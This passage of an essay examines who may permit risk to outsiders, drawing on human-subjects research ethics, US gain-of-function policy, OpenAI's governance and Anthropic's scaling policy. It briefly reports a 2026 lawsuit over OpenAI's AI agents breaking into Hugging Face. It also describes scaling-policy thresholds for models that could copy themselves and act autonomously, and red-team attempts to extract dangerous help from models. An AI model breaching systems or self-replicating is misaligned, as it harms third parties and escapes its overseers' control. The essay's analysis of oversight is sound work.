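In 1966 Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, published an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* describing 22 studies he thought unethical. He left out the researchers' names, but they worked at respected institutions. In one study, doctors injected live cancer cells into 22 hospital patients, telling them only that they were getting some cells. In another, researchers deliberately gave hepatitis to children at a state institution for the mentally disabled. In a third, doctors withheld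 penicillin from servicemen with streptococcal infections, some of whom then developed rheumatic fever. Beecher had collected 50 examples, and only two mentioned consent.

These researchers claimed a permission they didn't have. They couldn't appeal to consent, and the Nuremberg judges had found that the good of society was not enough by itself to justify such research. The rule was nearly twenty years old, so they also couldn't say that nobody had thought of it yet.

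Beecher still thought the most reliable safeguard was a conscientious and compassionate investigator rather than rules. Companies that write their own safety rules rely on a similar hope. The Tuskegee study is strong evidence against Beecher's view. From 1932, doctors of the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men with syphilis in Macon County, Alabama, and about 200 without it, to see how the disease progressed without treatment. The doctors told the men they were treating them for "bad blood". When penicillin became the standard treatment in the 1940s, they kept it from the men.

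The doctors didn't hide the Tuskegee study from their colleagues, and they published reports on it from 1936 onwards. Peter Buxtun, who interviewed venereal disease patients for the Public Health Service, began objecting in 1966. Three years later the government convened a panel to consider his complaint, and its members, mostly doctors, decided that the study should continue. Buxtun then took the story to the press. The Associated Press published it in July 1972, and the study ended within months. The study had been reviewed, but the reviewers shared the researchers' idea of what mattered, and nobody on the panel represented the men.

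Since 1966 the Public Health Service had required institutions that took its grants to have a committee review research on people. Congress wrote this requirement into law with the National Research Act of 1974, and an institution that ignored the rules could now lose federal money. In 2001, for example, a healthy volunteer named Ellen Roche died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, and the following month federal regulators suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people.

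The Act also created a national commission to work out the principles behind the rules. At most five of its eleven members could be researchers who studied human subjects, so researchers couldn't outvote the other members. The commission published its Belmont Report in 1979. Two of the report's principles, respect for persons and beneficence, support informed consent and the weighing of risks against benefits, which the Nuremberg judges had already required. A third principle, justice, added the question of who bears the risks and who gets the benefits. The Public Health Service, for example, had used poor Black farmers to study a disease that other people get too.

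### What the institution permits beyond consent

For the most part, the institution created no permission and only stopped researchers from doing what had always been wrong. When a healthy adult understands a risk and agrees to it, consent is most of what makes the exposure permissible, and review guards against researchers who fool themselves or their subjects.

But researchers do now have at least one role permission in the full sense. Since 1996, US rules have allowed them to test emergency treatments, such as those for cardiac arrest, on unconscious people who can't consent. The existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the patient must stand to benefit directly. A review board must approve the trial, the researchers must consult the local community and publish their plans beforehand, and an independent committee must monitor the data. A doctor who ran the same trial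 on her own authority would wrong her patients, even if she used the same drug and were equally skilled.

Applbaum could reply that the checks only make it likely that the risk is reasonable, so that a patient could accept it, and that they don't create a permission here either. This may be the better description, but it doesn't help a researcher who lacks the checks, because her patients have only her word that the risk is reasonable.

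### Risk to people who never enter a study

All these protections are for research subjects. Under US rules, review boards are not even supposed to count the long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. Janet Parker, who was not a research subject, was a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school. In 1978 she worked on the floor above a laboratory that kept smallpox virus. She caught it, by a route that is still disputed, and is the last person known to have died of the disease.

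In 2011 the same kind of risk became an international controversy. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. H5N1 rarely passed between people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The researchers wanted to learn which mutations health officials should watch for. If an altered virus had escaped and spread, it could have endangered people all over the world who had no part in the experiment.

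Two epidemiologists, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, estimated in 2014 that a year of such work in one laboratory had a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic. Multiplying that chance by the likely death toll, they got an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each laboratory-year. Fouchier calculated that an infection in his laboratory would spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years. Much of the gap arises because Lipsitch and Inglesby started from recorded infections in American high-containment laboratories, while Fouchier relied on the extra precautions in his own. He may have been right about his laboratory, but he also wanted to do the experiments, and the people at risk had no reason to let him settle the question.

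Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that flu researchers voluntarily halted work on H5N1 until early 2013, the month before the US government issued new rules for research on certain pathogens. Federal laboratories then had several accidents, one of which may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax. In October 2014 the White House paused new funding for experiments expected to make the viruses that cause flu, SARS or MERS more dangerous in mammals.

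The pause lasted until December 2017. The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, was accepting such proposals again with an extra stage of review. A panel in the health department now had to ask whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the benefits to society justified the risk. The guidance also listed respect for persons, beneficence and justice, so the Belmont principles now applied to people outside the study. But the panel worked in private, and the public learned in 2019 from a report in *Science* that the government had approved two flu projects.

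### Where US policy stands in 2026

In May 2024 the White House published broader rules. Lipsitch gave them an A minus but was disappointed that the public still wouldn't get detailed information about risky projects, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024) in the *New York Times*. The rules never came into force. They were due to start on 6 May 2025, but an executive order the day before told officials to revise or replace them within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Officials missed that deadline, to some dismay among critics of the research (Reason, 2025). Meanwhile the government suspended work that the order might cover. According to a Chinese article on the dispute, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), it paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads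 slowly and is treatable.

The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026. It bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways and could have serious consequences for society. The seven include making a pathogen spread more easily and bringing back an extinct one. Wain-Hobson welcomes the policy in the essay *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* and notes that most of the seven categories already appeared in a 2004 expert report.

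Work that might fall into one of these categories goes through several stages:

- The lead scientist must state in writing whether the project could qualify.
- If it could, a committee at her institution, with at least five members and no conflicts of interest, helps her assess the risks and benefits and plan how to keep the work out of the banned categories.
- A single national review body, which must publish its members' names and report each year on its recommendations, then advises the funder on whether to go ahead.
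- If the work turns out to be dangerous after all, she must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current grants and up to five years of federal life-science funding. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations by scientists that their work isn't covered.

In September 2026, projects flagged by the earlier order were still on hold until the funder set its own requirements, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. The policy takes effect in mid-November, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). Scientists disagree about the policy. The American Society for Microbiology (2026) argued that shutting down such broad categories of work will leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Lipsitch, who had long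 wanted tighter control, said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

Privately funded work is a bigger gap. The policy says that stopping all such research would take new legislation. Laboratories with no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, though separate regulations cover a list of named pathogens. Purely computational design of new organisms is also outside the ban, unless it involves a foreign country or body that the government considers a concern. A private company that tests a new drug on American volunteers needs a review board's approval, whoever is paying, so those volunteers, who can refuse to take part, have more complete protection than the people whom privately funded pathogen research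 might put at risk.

### What is left when nobody can consent

Lipsitch and Alison Galvani argued in 2014 that parts of the Nuremberg Code should govern experiments that put whole populations at risk. Two of its requirements apply easily to such experiments. An experiment should seek benefits that no safer method could provide, and its risk shouldn't exceed the importance of the problem. The duty to stop when danger appears also applies, as does prior review by people with nothing to gain. The right to withdraw doesn't, because nobody can withdraw from a pandemic. Whether a population could consent through its representatives is a separate question, and individual signatures couldn't replace that collective consent.

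A volunteer can protect herself by turning down a study that a careless board approved. An outsider is not asked for consent, so the reviewers have to refuse on her behalf. Yet the 2026 policy encourages but does not require institutions to put members of the local community on their committees. Its list of experts for the national body includes specialists in ethics and law enforcement but no members of the public.

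The NIH's older rules on laboratory safety do better because they require each institution's biosafety committee to have at least two outside members who represent the surrounding community. NIH (2026) has proposed replacing them with rules under which each institution would have to post its committee's membership online and report any release that could put the community at risk.

Medical researchers acquired their safeguards in a bad order. They had principles by 1947 and a professional code by 1964, but US law gave people outside the profession real power over them only in 1974. Meanwhile, the men in Macon County went untreated. Permission to impose risk becomes plausible only once someone independent, with access to the facts, can block the act beforehand. That reviewer needs limits definite enough to apply and disclosure that doesn't depend on a whistleblower like Buxtun. Sanctions should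 come soon after, because a reviewer has little power if researchers can ignore the decision. The rules then need to cover everyone who does the work, or the riskiest projects can move to where the rules don't apply.

For most dangerous activities, punishment after the fact can make up for some weakness in prior review, but not where a single mistake might kill millions. Someone must have the power to refuse those activities before they begin. The 2014 pause got this order roughly right, because the government stopped funding the experiments and wrote a review procedure before letting funding resume. But it kept the reviewers' work too private.

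A lab leader can use the same sequence to answer the worry about who goes first. She can build and sell models whose risks fall on customers who understand them, just as Reed could experiment on volunteers who had signed his contract. If a model might endanger the public, her position is closer to Fouchier's. Because her role is new, she has a reason to ask for reviewers who can reject such a model, and to hold it back until they exist.

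## OpenAI's leadership, who can remove it, and whether it is an ordinary executive post

A lab leader who wants reviewers who can refuse her can begin with the people who already have power over her. OpenAI's history shows in some detail who these people are. The founders wrote down the organisation's purpose, the board once dismissed its chief executive, two state attorneys general attached conditions to its structure, and one of the founders asked a court to remove its leaders. This record makes OpenAI a good test of the first condition, a settled institution.

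### The mandate its founders wrote

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The founders thought a public charity would be "the most effective vehicle" for this mission, according to OpenAI's (2025) letter to California's attorney general.

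OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary must act loyally for someone else, as a trustee does for the children whose inheritance he manages. OpenAI also made a promise in the Charter that few companies would make. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Typically, this would happen when the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

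OpenAI set its own mandate. Its staff wrote the Charter with advice from people inside and outside the organisation, and its leaders have kept rewording their purpose since. Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts, noticed that the mission statement in the 2024 tax filing no longer included the word "safely". In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles, which, according to Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed*, omit both the sentence about fiduciary duty and the promise to stop competing. The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, partly because an agreement with California obliges the company to publish it. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of OpenAI's critics, points out that the company has given little public sign of how it now regards the promise to stop competing and help instead.

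The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit alone chose who sat on its board. They also appointed the chief executive and could dismiss him by majority vote. Their standard for these decisions was the charitable mission. They kept these powers in 2019, when OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit to raise money. The company capped what investors could earn and warned them to think of their investment in the spirit of a donation.

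### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed Altman: Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three directors from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave the public almost no details. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board and learned of the dismissal shortly before the public did.

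The directors had the authority to dismiss the chief executive, and they could appeal to the standard of whether the company was serving humanity. They couldn't judge that if they couldn't trust what he told them. The *New York Times* reported that when executives warned that the dismissal could destroy OpenAI, Toner replied that this could be consistent with the mission. Her reply fits the Charter, in which OpenAI promised to count its mission as fulfilled if its work helped others to succeed, though it must have sounded mad to anyone who thought of OpenAI as a business.

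By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. Some 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned. Many employees expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became its chair. In March 2024 OpenAI published the conclusions of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The lawyers found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct hadn't made dismissal necessary. They attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. Altman then rejoined the board.

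OpenAI's board may simply have botched a firing, as other boards have. In 2014 the board of Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain, fired its chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, and staff and shoppers rebelled until he came back and bought out the relatives who had opposed him. But nobody's safety depended on that outcome. At OpenAI, the directors were the only people in the dispute with a legal duty to the public, and they were overruled by employees with shares and a large investor. The dismissal might have held if the directors had explained themselves better. The rules allowed them to remove the chief executive, but he was back within a week.

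### The terms of the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's leaders later proposed a bigger change, which would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the charity is incorporated, and California, where it operates, had the power to object. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's Kathy Jennings opened her review in October 2024, and she and California's Rob Bonta pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge.

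A year later both let a revised plan go ahead. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26 percent of the company, a stake worth $130 billion.

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out who holds power under the new arrangement and what they must consider:

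- The Foundation's board appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them. Only the appointing power is described as "sole", which may leave room for shareholders to remove directors too.
- On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission. They may not take shareholders' financial interests into account.
- A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow.
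- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the corporation's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.

A chief executive who has to satisfy that committee is in a position somewhat like that of a medical researcher before a review board. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its questions had delayed others. This is some evidence against the view of Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The failed dismissal of 2023 is also, in a way, evidence against his view.

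The weaker part is the Foundation's board. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign page critical of the company, it had 11 members in October 2026, and nine of them, including Altman, also sat on the corporation's board. So Altman has a seat on the board that appoints the directors who can dismiss him. The second member who sat only on the Foundation's board, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before California's deadline for adding someone like him. The corporation's board decides which of its own members count as independent. Not For Private Gain points out that two directors who joined in July 2026 run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. The coalition also found no public evidence that the safety committee, whose members are part-time, has any staff of its own.

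The Foundation's control is not permanent either. It rests on a special class of shares, which the memorandum lets the Foundation's board give up. The board must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, and he can hire experts to study the plan at the Foundation's expense. If he objected, he would still have to go to court. OpenAI is reportedly planning to list on the stock market in 2027 or sooner, and its critics want it to confirm that the Foundation's powers will survive the listing.

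On paper, OpenAI has gone further towards a settled institution than most companies. It has a stated purpose, a body that can stop a release, and a public official who has a duty to outsiders and is entitled to notice and information. Bonta showed that he will use his office in November 2026, when he sued both the Foundation and the corporation over the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He brought claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). But a state could bring such claims against many kinds of business, and no court has yet tested his. The arrangement has also changed twice in ten years and may soon change again, so it isn't yet a lasting one. Most of the people with the strongest powers inside it would also have to use those powers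 against a group that includes themselves.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk asked a court to force out Altman, which the board had failed to achieve. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, left in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of stealing a charity. He wanted the court to remove both men from their posts, undo the restructuring and make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). His main claim was breach of charitable trust, meaning that the leaders had used gifts for a purpose other than the one they were given for. A trial on that claim would have come close to a legal test of whether OpenAI's leaders had kept to their mandate.

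The court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland took about 90 minutes to find that Musk had sued too late, because he had known about the conduct he complained of as early as 2021. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary, explains that jurors were instructed on the verdict form to skip the question of betrayal once they found the claims out of time. OpenAI's lawyer nevertheless said afterwards that the organisation had been faithful to its mission.

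Musk has said he will appeal, but when the commentary appeared, he was still waiting for the judge to issue the separate final judgment that would let him do so. The rest of his case is about whether OpenAI and Microsoft broke competition law, which has little to do with what the founders promised.

Musk was poorly suited to represent outsiders, since he stood to gain from the break-up of a rival, but the law gives them few other representatives. Courts mostly leave it to attorneys general and people with a special stake to police charities, and being a member of humanity doesn't count as a special stake. During the trial, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked Bonta to revisit his deal in light of the evidence, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), but he was free to ignore them.

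### What a chief executive may do

A defender of lab leaders can reply that OpenAI's unusual governance structure doesn't matter, because Altman is a chief executive, as Dario Amodei is at Anthropic. Companies have had chief executives for generations, and company law, auditors, boards and business schools have defined the role. If the role is already settled, so are its permissions, and nobody has to wait for a new institution to develop around AI.

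The reply is right that chief executives have permissions other people lack. Someone who set out to destroy a neighbour's livelihood would be a bad neighbour, but a chief executive who opens a better shop across the road and bankrupts the old one has usually done nothing wrong. The question is what justifies her, and how far that justification extends.

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known answer in a 1970 essay, *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*. He argued that an executive is an employee of the company's owners. Her job is to do what they want, which is usually to make as much money as possible while obeying the law and "ethical custom". If she spends the company's money on social causes instead, she is in effect taxing shareholders, customers or workers and deciding how to spend the proceeds, though nobody elected her. On this view, she can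 ignore many considerations, such as whether the world needs the company's product.

But on this view the executive acts for the owners, and owners can't hand over a right they never had. A shareholder who may not poison her neighbour's well doesn't gain that right by hiring a manager. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Friedman wrote that a man who pollutes a stream is in effect "forcing others to exchange good water for bad", and he counted such harm to third parties among the good reasons for government to step in.

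In the 1970 essay, Friedman denied that an executive should spend more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interest recommends. A lab leader could take this as permission to be no safer than the law requires, which so far is little. I think that is a fair reading of the sentence but a misuse of the argument. Friedman left pollution to the legislature because he assumed the legislature could deal with it. That assumption fails when a danger is new and the company knows much more about it than any legislator does. Friedman's rule also requires executives to follow ethical custom, and no custom lets a business gamble with strangers' lives just because the law doesn't yet forbid it.

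The market failures approach, which the University of Toronto philosopher Joseph Heath develops in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), gives chief executives a better-founded permission with clearer limits. Two petrol stations on the same corner would both be better off if they agreed on a high price. We forbid the agreement and make them compete so that drivers get cheaper petrol. Under the right conditions, such competition leads to an efficient outcome, meaning that no change could help anyone without hurting someone else. That is why a chief executive may try to ruin a competitor. This is a role permission in the full sense, because its justification depends on her place in a competitive market.

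The same reasoning limits what she may do. Competition has these benefits only when firms make money by offering better or cheaper goods, not by profiting from their customers' ignorance, keeping competitors out by unfair means, or pushing their costs onto people who never agreed to bear them. Laws can't prevent all of this, so Heath holds that managers must refrain from it even where it's legal, whereas Friedman's view leaves executives freer where the law has gaps. For Heath, managers should, among other things, keep harm to third parties to a minimum and not oppose regulation that would correct a market failure.

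### Large risks that nobody pays for

Exposing outsiders to a catastrophe is a very clear case of shifting harm onto others. A farmer who has never used ChatGPT gets nothing from OpenAI for bearing the risk that one of its models helps someone make a pathogen. The company also couldn't fully compensate the victims afterwards. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reported that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion at the time of the Musk trial. US regulators commonly value the prevention of one death at around $13 million. At that rate, OpenAI's entire value would cover about 65,000 deaths, and the company would be worth less after a disaster on that scale. Shareholders would never have to pay for anything worse, so they have no financial reason to care whether a disaster kills a hundred thousand people or a hundred million.

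A defender could reply that Heath asks managers to minimise harm to outsiders, not eliminate it, and that every delivery van puts pedestrians at some risk. That's true, but the pedestrians benefit from deliveries and often drive too, the law requires the van to be insured, and the worst crash kills a few people. Everyone with a licence also has the same permission to drive. The defender could also argue that AI's benefits to people who never pay for it should count against the risk. Perhaps they should, but a garage chemist could make the same argument, and Heath's justification for competition doesn't allow a large gain to one person to cancel the death of another.

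A deeper difficulty comes from the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, who showed in 1956 that when a market fails in one way, removing its other failures doesn't necessarily make it more efficient and may make it less so. A lab leader might therefore ask why she should act as if she worked in an ideal market when she plainly doesn't. This is a problem for Heath, whose rules depend on that ideal. But the same argument weakens her case, because her special permission was also justified by the efficiency of competition.

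The hardest case for this argument is an executive who imposes large risks that her company couldn't pay for, as the heads of nuclear power companies do. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits how much an American operator would have to pay after an accident, so part of the cost of a very bad one would fall on other people. But Congress voted for that limit, and the operator needs a federal licence. Inspectors can order the plant to shut, and the company must buy insurance and contribute to an industry-wide fund. The executive's title can't be what permits her to impose the risk, because the head of a supermarket chain has the same title and may not run a reactor.

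Altman has less use for this reply than other lab leaders. The California terms forbid the corporation's directors to consider shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security matters, whereas Friedman's executive is supposed to serve those interests. OpenAI has therefore agreed that its leaders don't hold an ordinary executive post when they make the decisions that might need a special permission. The reply fits Mark Zuckerberg of Meta better, but his post offers outsiders even less protection, because he controls most of the shareholders' votes and nobody can dismiss him against his will.

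### Whether a duty to humanity permits more

Friedman accepted that people may set up a corporation for a charitable purpose, such as running a hospital or a school, and that its manager should then pursue that purpose instead of profit. A hospital manager should use the hospital's money and staff for that purpose, but it doesn't entitle her to take a kidney from a passer-by, however many patients need one.

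OpenAI's claim is more ambitious, though, because a fiduciary may sometimes take risks with what belongs to someone else. A guardian can consent to dangerous chemotherapy for a child, and a trustee can invest an orphan's inheritance in shares that may fall, but a stranger who did either would commit a serious wrong. So if lab leaders stood to humanity as a guardian stands to a child, they might be permitted to accept some chance of disaster on everyone's behalf in return for new medicines and greater wealth, provided they judged carefully and loyally. This seems to me the best argument that claiming a duty to humanity could expand what a lab leader may do.

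The comparison of OpenAI's leaders to guardians or trustees of humanity fails because the company's founders appointed themselves. Guardians and trustees get their powers from parents, courts or the person whose money it is, and a court can replace them if they abuse those powers. A man who promises to look after his neighbour's garden takes on a duty to do so, but his promise doesn't give him the right to dig up her roses. Most of humanity also consists of adults, who don't need a guardian to decide for them which dangers are worth running.

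Under Delaware law, the Foundation's directors owe part of this duty to the public, and the attorney general can enforce it. But the law entrusts the directors only with the charity's assets and its control of the company. Jennings and Bonta, the elected attorneys general of Delaware and California, agreed not to object to a corporate reorganisation, but they didn't accept the risks of any model on behalf of eight billion people.

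The law mostly gives a fiduciary extra duties. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, asks whether OpenAI can save both humanity and its shareholders. The title echoes a 1928 opinion by the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, in a case about a man who had taken a valuable lease for himself without telling his business partner. Cardozo held that people in such a relationship owe each other "something stricter than the morals of the market place". By that standard, a chief executive who calls himself humanity's fiduciary gives up some of the freedom that an ordinary one has. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in companies that do business with OpenAI. An ordinary company might tolerate that if he disclosed the stakes and stayed out of the deals, but a trustee with similar interests would normally need the consent of a court or of the beneficiaries.

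Latsonas also tells a story about a friend who lectures everyone for years on how eating meat endangers humanity, then orders a steak after deciding that saving humanity may not require veganism. A duty doesn't much restrain someone who can reinterpret it this easily. But most of the Charter consists of limits that OpenAI accepted, such as avoiding uses of AI that harm humanity and minimizing conflicts of interest.

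However, OpenAI also wrote that to deal with AGI's effects on society it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), Altman and Brockman made a similar claim in an essay for ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, calling it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Even if OpenAI has a duty to stay in front, its leaders may not do whatever that requires, because a duty to reach a goal gives nobody a right to use impermissible means, as Nagel's example of the Mafia contract showed.

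Altman and Brockman accept part of this, since they also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. The Charter's provision is even more modest, because it allows OpenAI to fulfil its mission by helping someone else build AGI safely. OpenAI's duty to humanity therefore never requires it to build a model it has no permission to build.

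## Anthropic's scaling policy and limits rewritten by those they bind

OpenAI's leaders gain little from the duty to humanity they wrote for themselves. A lab might hope to gain more by limiting itself, since a promise to stop when its models become too dangerous seems to give it a better claim to carry on until then. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, made the best-known promise of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risk from its models. The company dropped the promise in 2026.

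### The promise to pause

The first version of the policy (Anthropic, 2023) sorted AI models into safety levels loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Level 1 covered harmless systems, such as a chess program, and Level 2 covered Claude 2, the company's model at the time. A model would reach Level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse beyond what search engines and textbooks already made possible, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and act on its own. Anthropic counted thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as a catastrophe.

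Each level came with precautions. Before training a Level 3 model, Anthropic would have to protect its systems well enough that attackers without government backing were unlikely to steal it. Before releasing one, it would have experts try to get dangerous help from the model, and would release it only if they found no risk of catastrophe. If the company became able to build a more powerful model before it could take the matching precautions, it would pause training or delay the release. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to British government proposals, called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's policy. Outsiders understood it the same way, including the research organisation GovAI, which published *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

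Anthropic also ruled out the common excuse that other companies' models are dangerous too. It said it would measure a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI systems. It wrote in a footnote that the fact that other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to."

Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) several times by May 2025, but still described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

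### What the company changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains two sets of precautions. Anthropic plans to take the first set whatever other companies do. The second, stricter set is a recommendation for the whole industry and would require a developer to make a strong argument that its models won't cause a catastrophe or help anyone else cause one. Anthropic hopes to meet these recommendations but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

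It still promises to delay development in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
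- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument about its own, Anthropic will wait until its precautions are at least as good as theirs.

A single careless competitor close behind Anthropic would release it from both promises.

Anthropic accepted some new duties in exchange. Every three to six months it must publish a report on its models' risks and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them. If it believes a model poses a significant risk, it must say so, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. Outside experts must review the report in certain cases.

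In a post about the changes, Anthropic (2026) explained why the old approach had become hard to maintain. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models had been released before they ended. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some precautions for the higher levels might also be impossible for one company to take alone. RAND, an American research institute, had described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". In the new policy, Anthropic also argues that if careful companies pause, careless ones will set the pace.

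Ambiguous tests seem a weak reason to drop a pledge to pause, since Anthropic's own practice was to take the precautions whenever it was unsure. The difficulty of the precautions is also an odd reason. The company had already warned in 2023 that meeting the higher levels might take technical breakthroughs, and a promise to wait matters most when the precautions are hard to achieve. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would see the danger and help, but they mostly hadn't. Their inaction explains the decision better than the other reasons and is a serious consideration, but people who took comfort from the pledge in 2023 had no reason to think it depended on government action.

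Anthropic deserves some credit for openly withdrawing the promise, which was better than quietly diluting the rules would have been. It says it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but decided this would betray the policy's purpose.

The company issued four more versions by July 2026. According to Anthropic's version log (2026), an April edit clarified that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where it had not promised to. In late November, Amodei announced that the company would wait until January to start training its next model. The delay may well have made people safer, but because it was optional, they can't hold him to it as they could have held him to a promise.

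### OpenAI's exception for a careless rival

OpenAI had moved in the same direction a year earlier. Its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets out which capabilities it tracks and which safeguards each requires. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI added a clause saying it may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stricter than that developer's.

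On paper, OpenAI kept more of its original commitment than Anthropic did. OpenAI has a general requirement with an exception that only a rival's actual release can trigger. Anthropic promises to delay only in exceptional cases, and that promise can lapse when a rival merely comes close. But OpenAI also decides for itself whether the conditions for its exception are met, and it will often want to release a model when it does so. The main safeguard against a self-serving judgment is the OpenAI Foundation's power to halt a release.

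### Who can refuse inside Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead, then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But if their case depends heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the danger rivals already create, the board and the trust must both approve the report. This check is valuable because that is the argument a company in a race is most likely to use.

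The chief executive and the scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, which has no veto. The company has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may not learn of a change until then.

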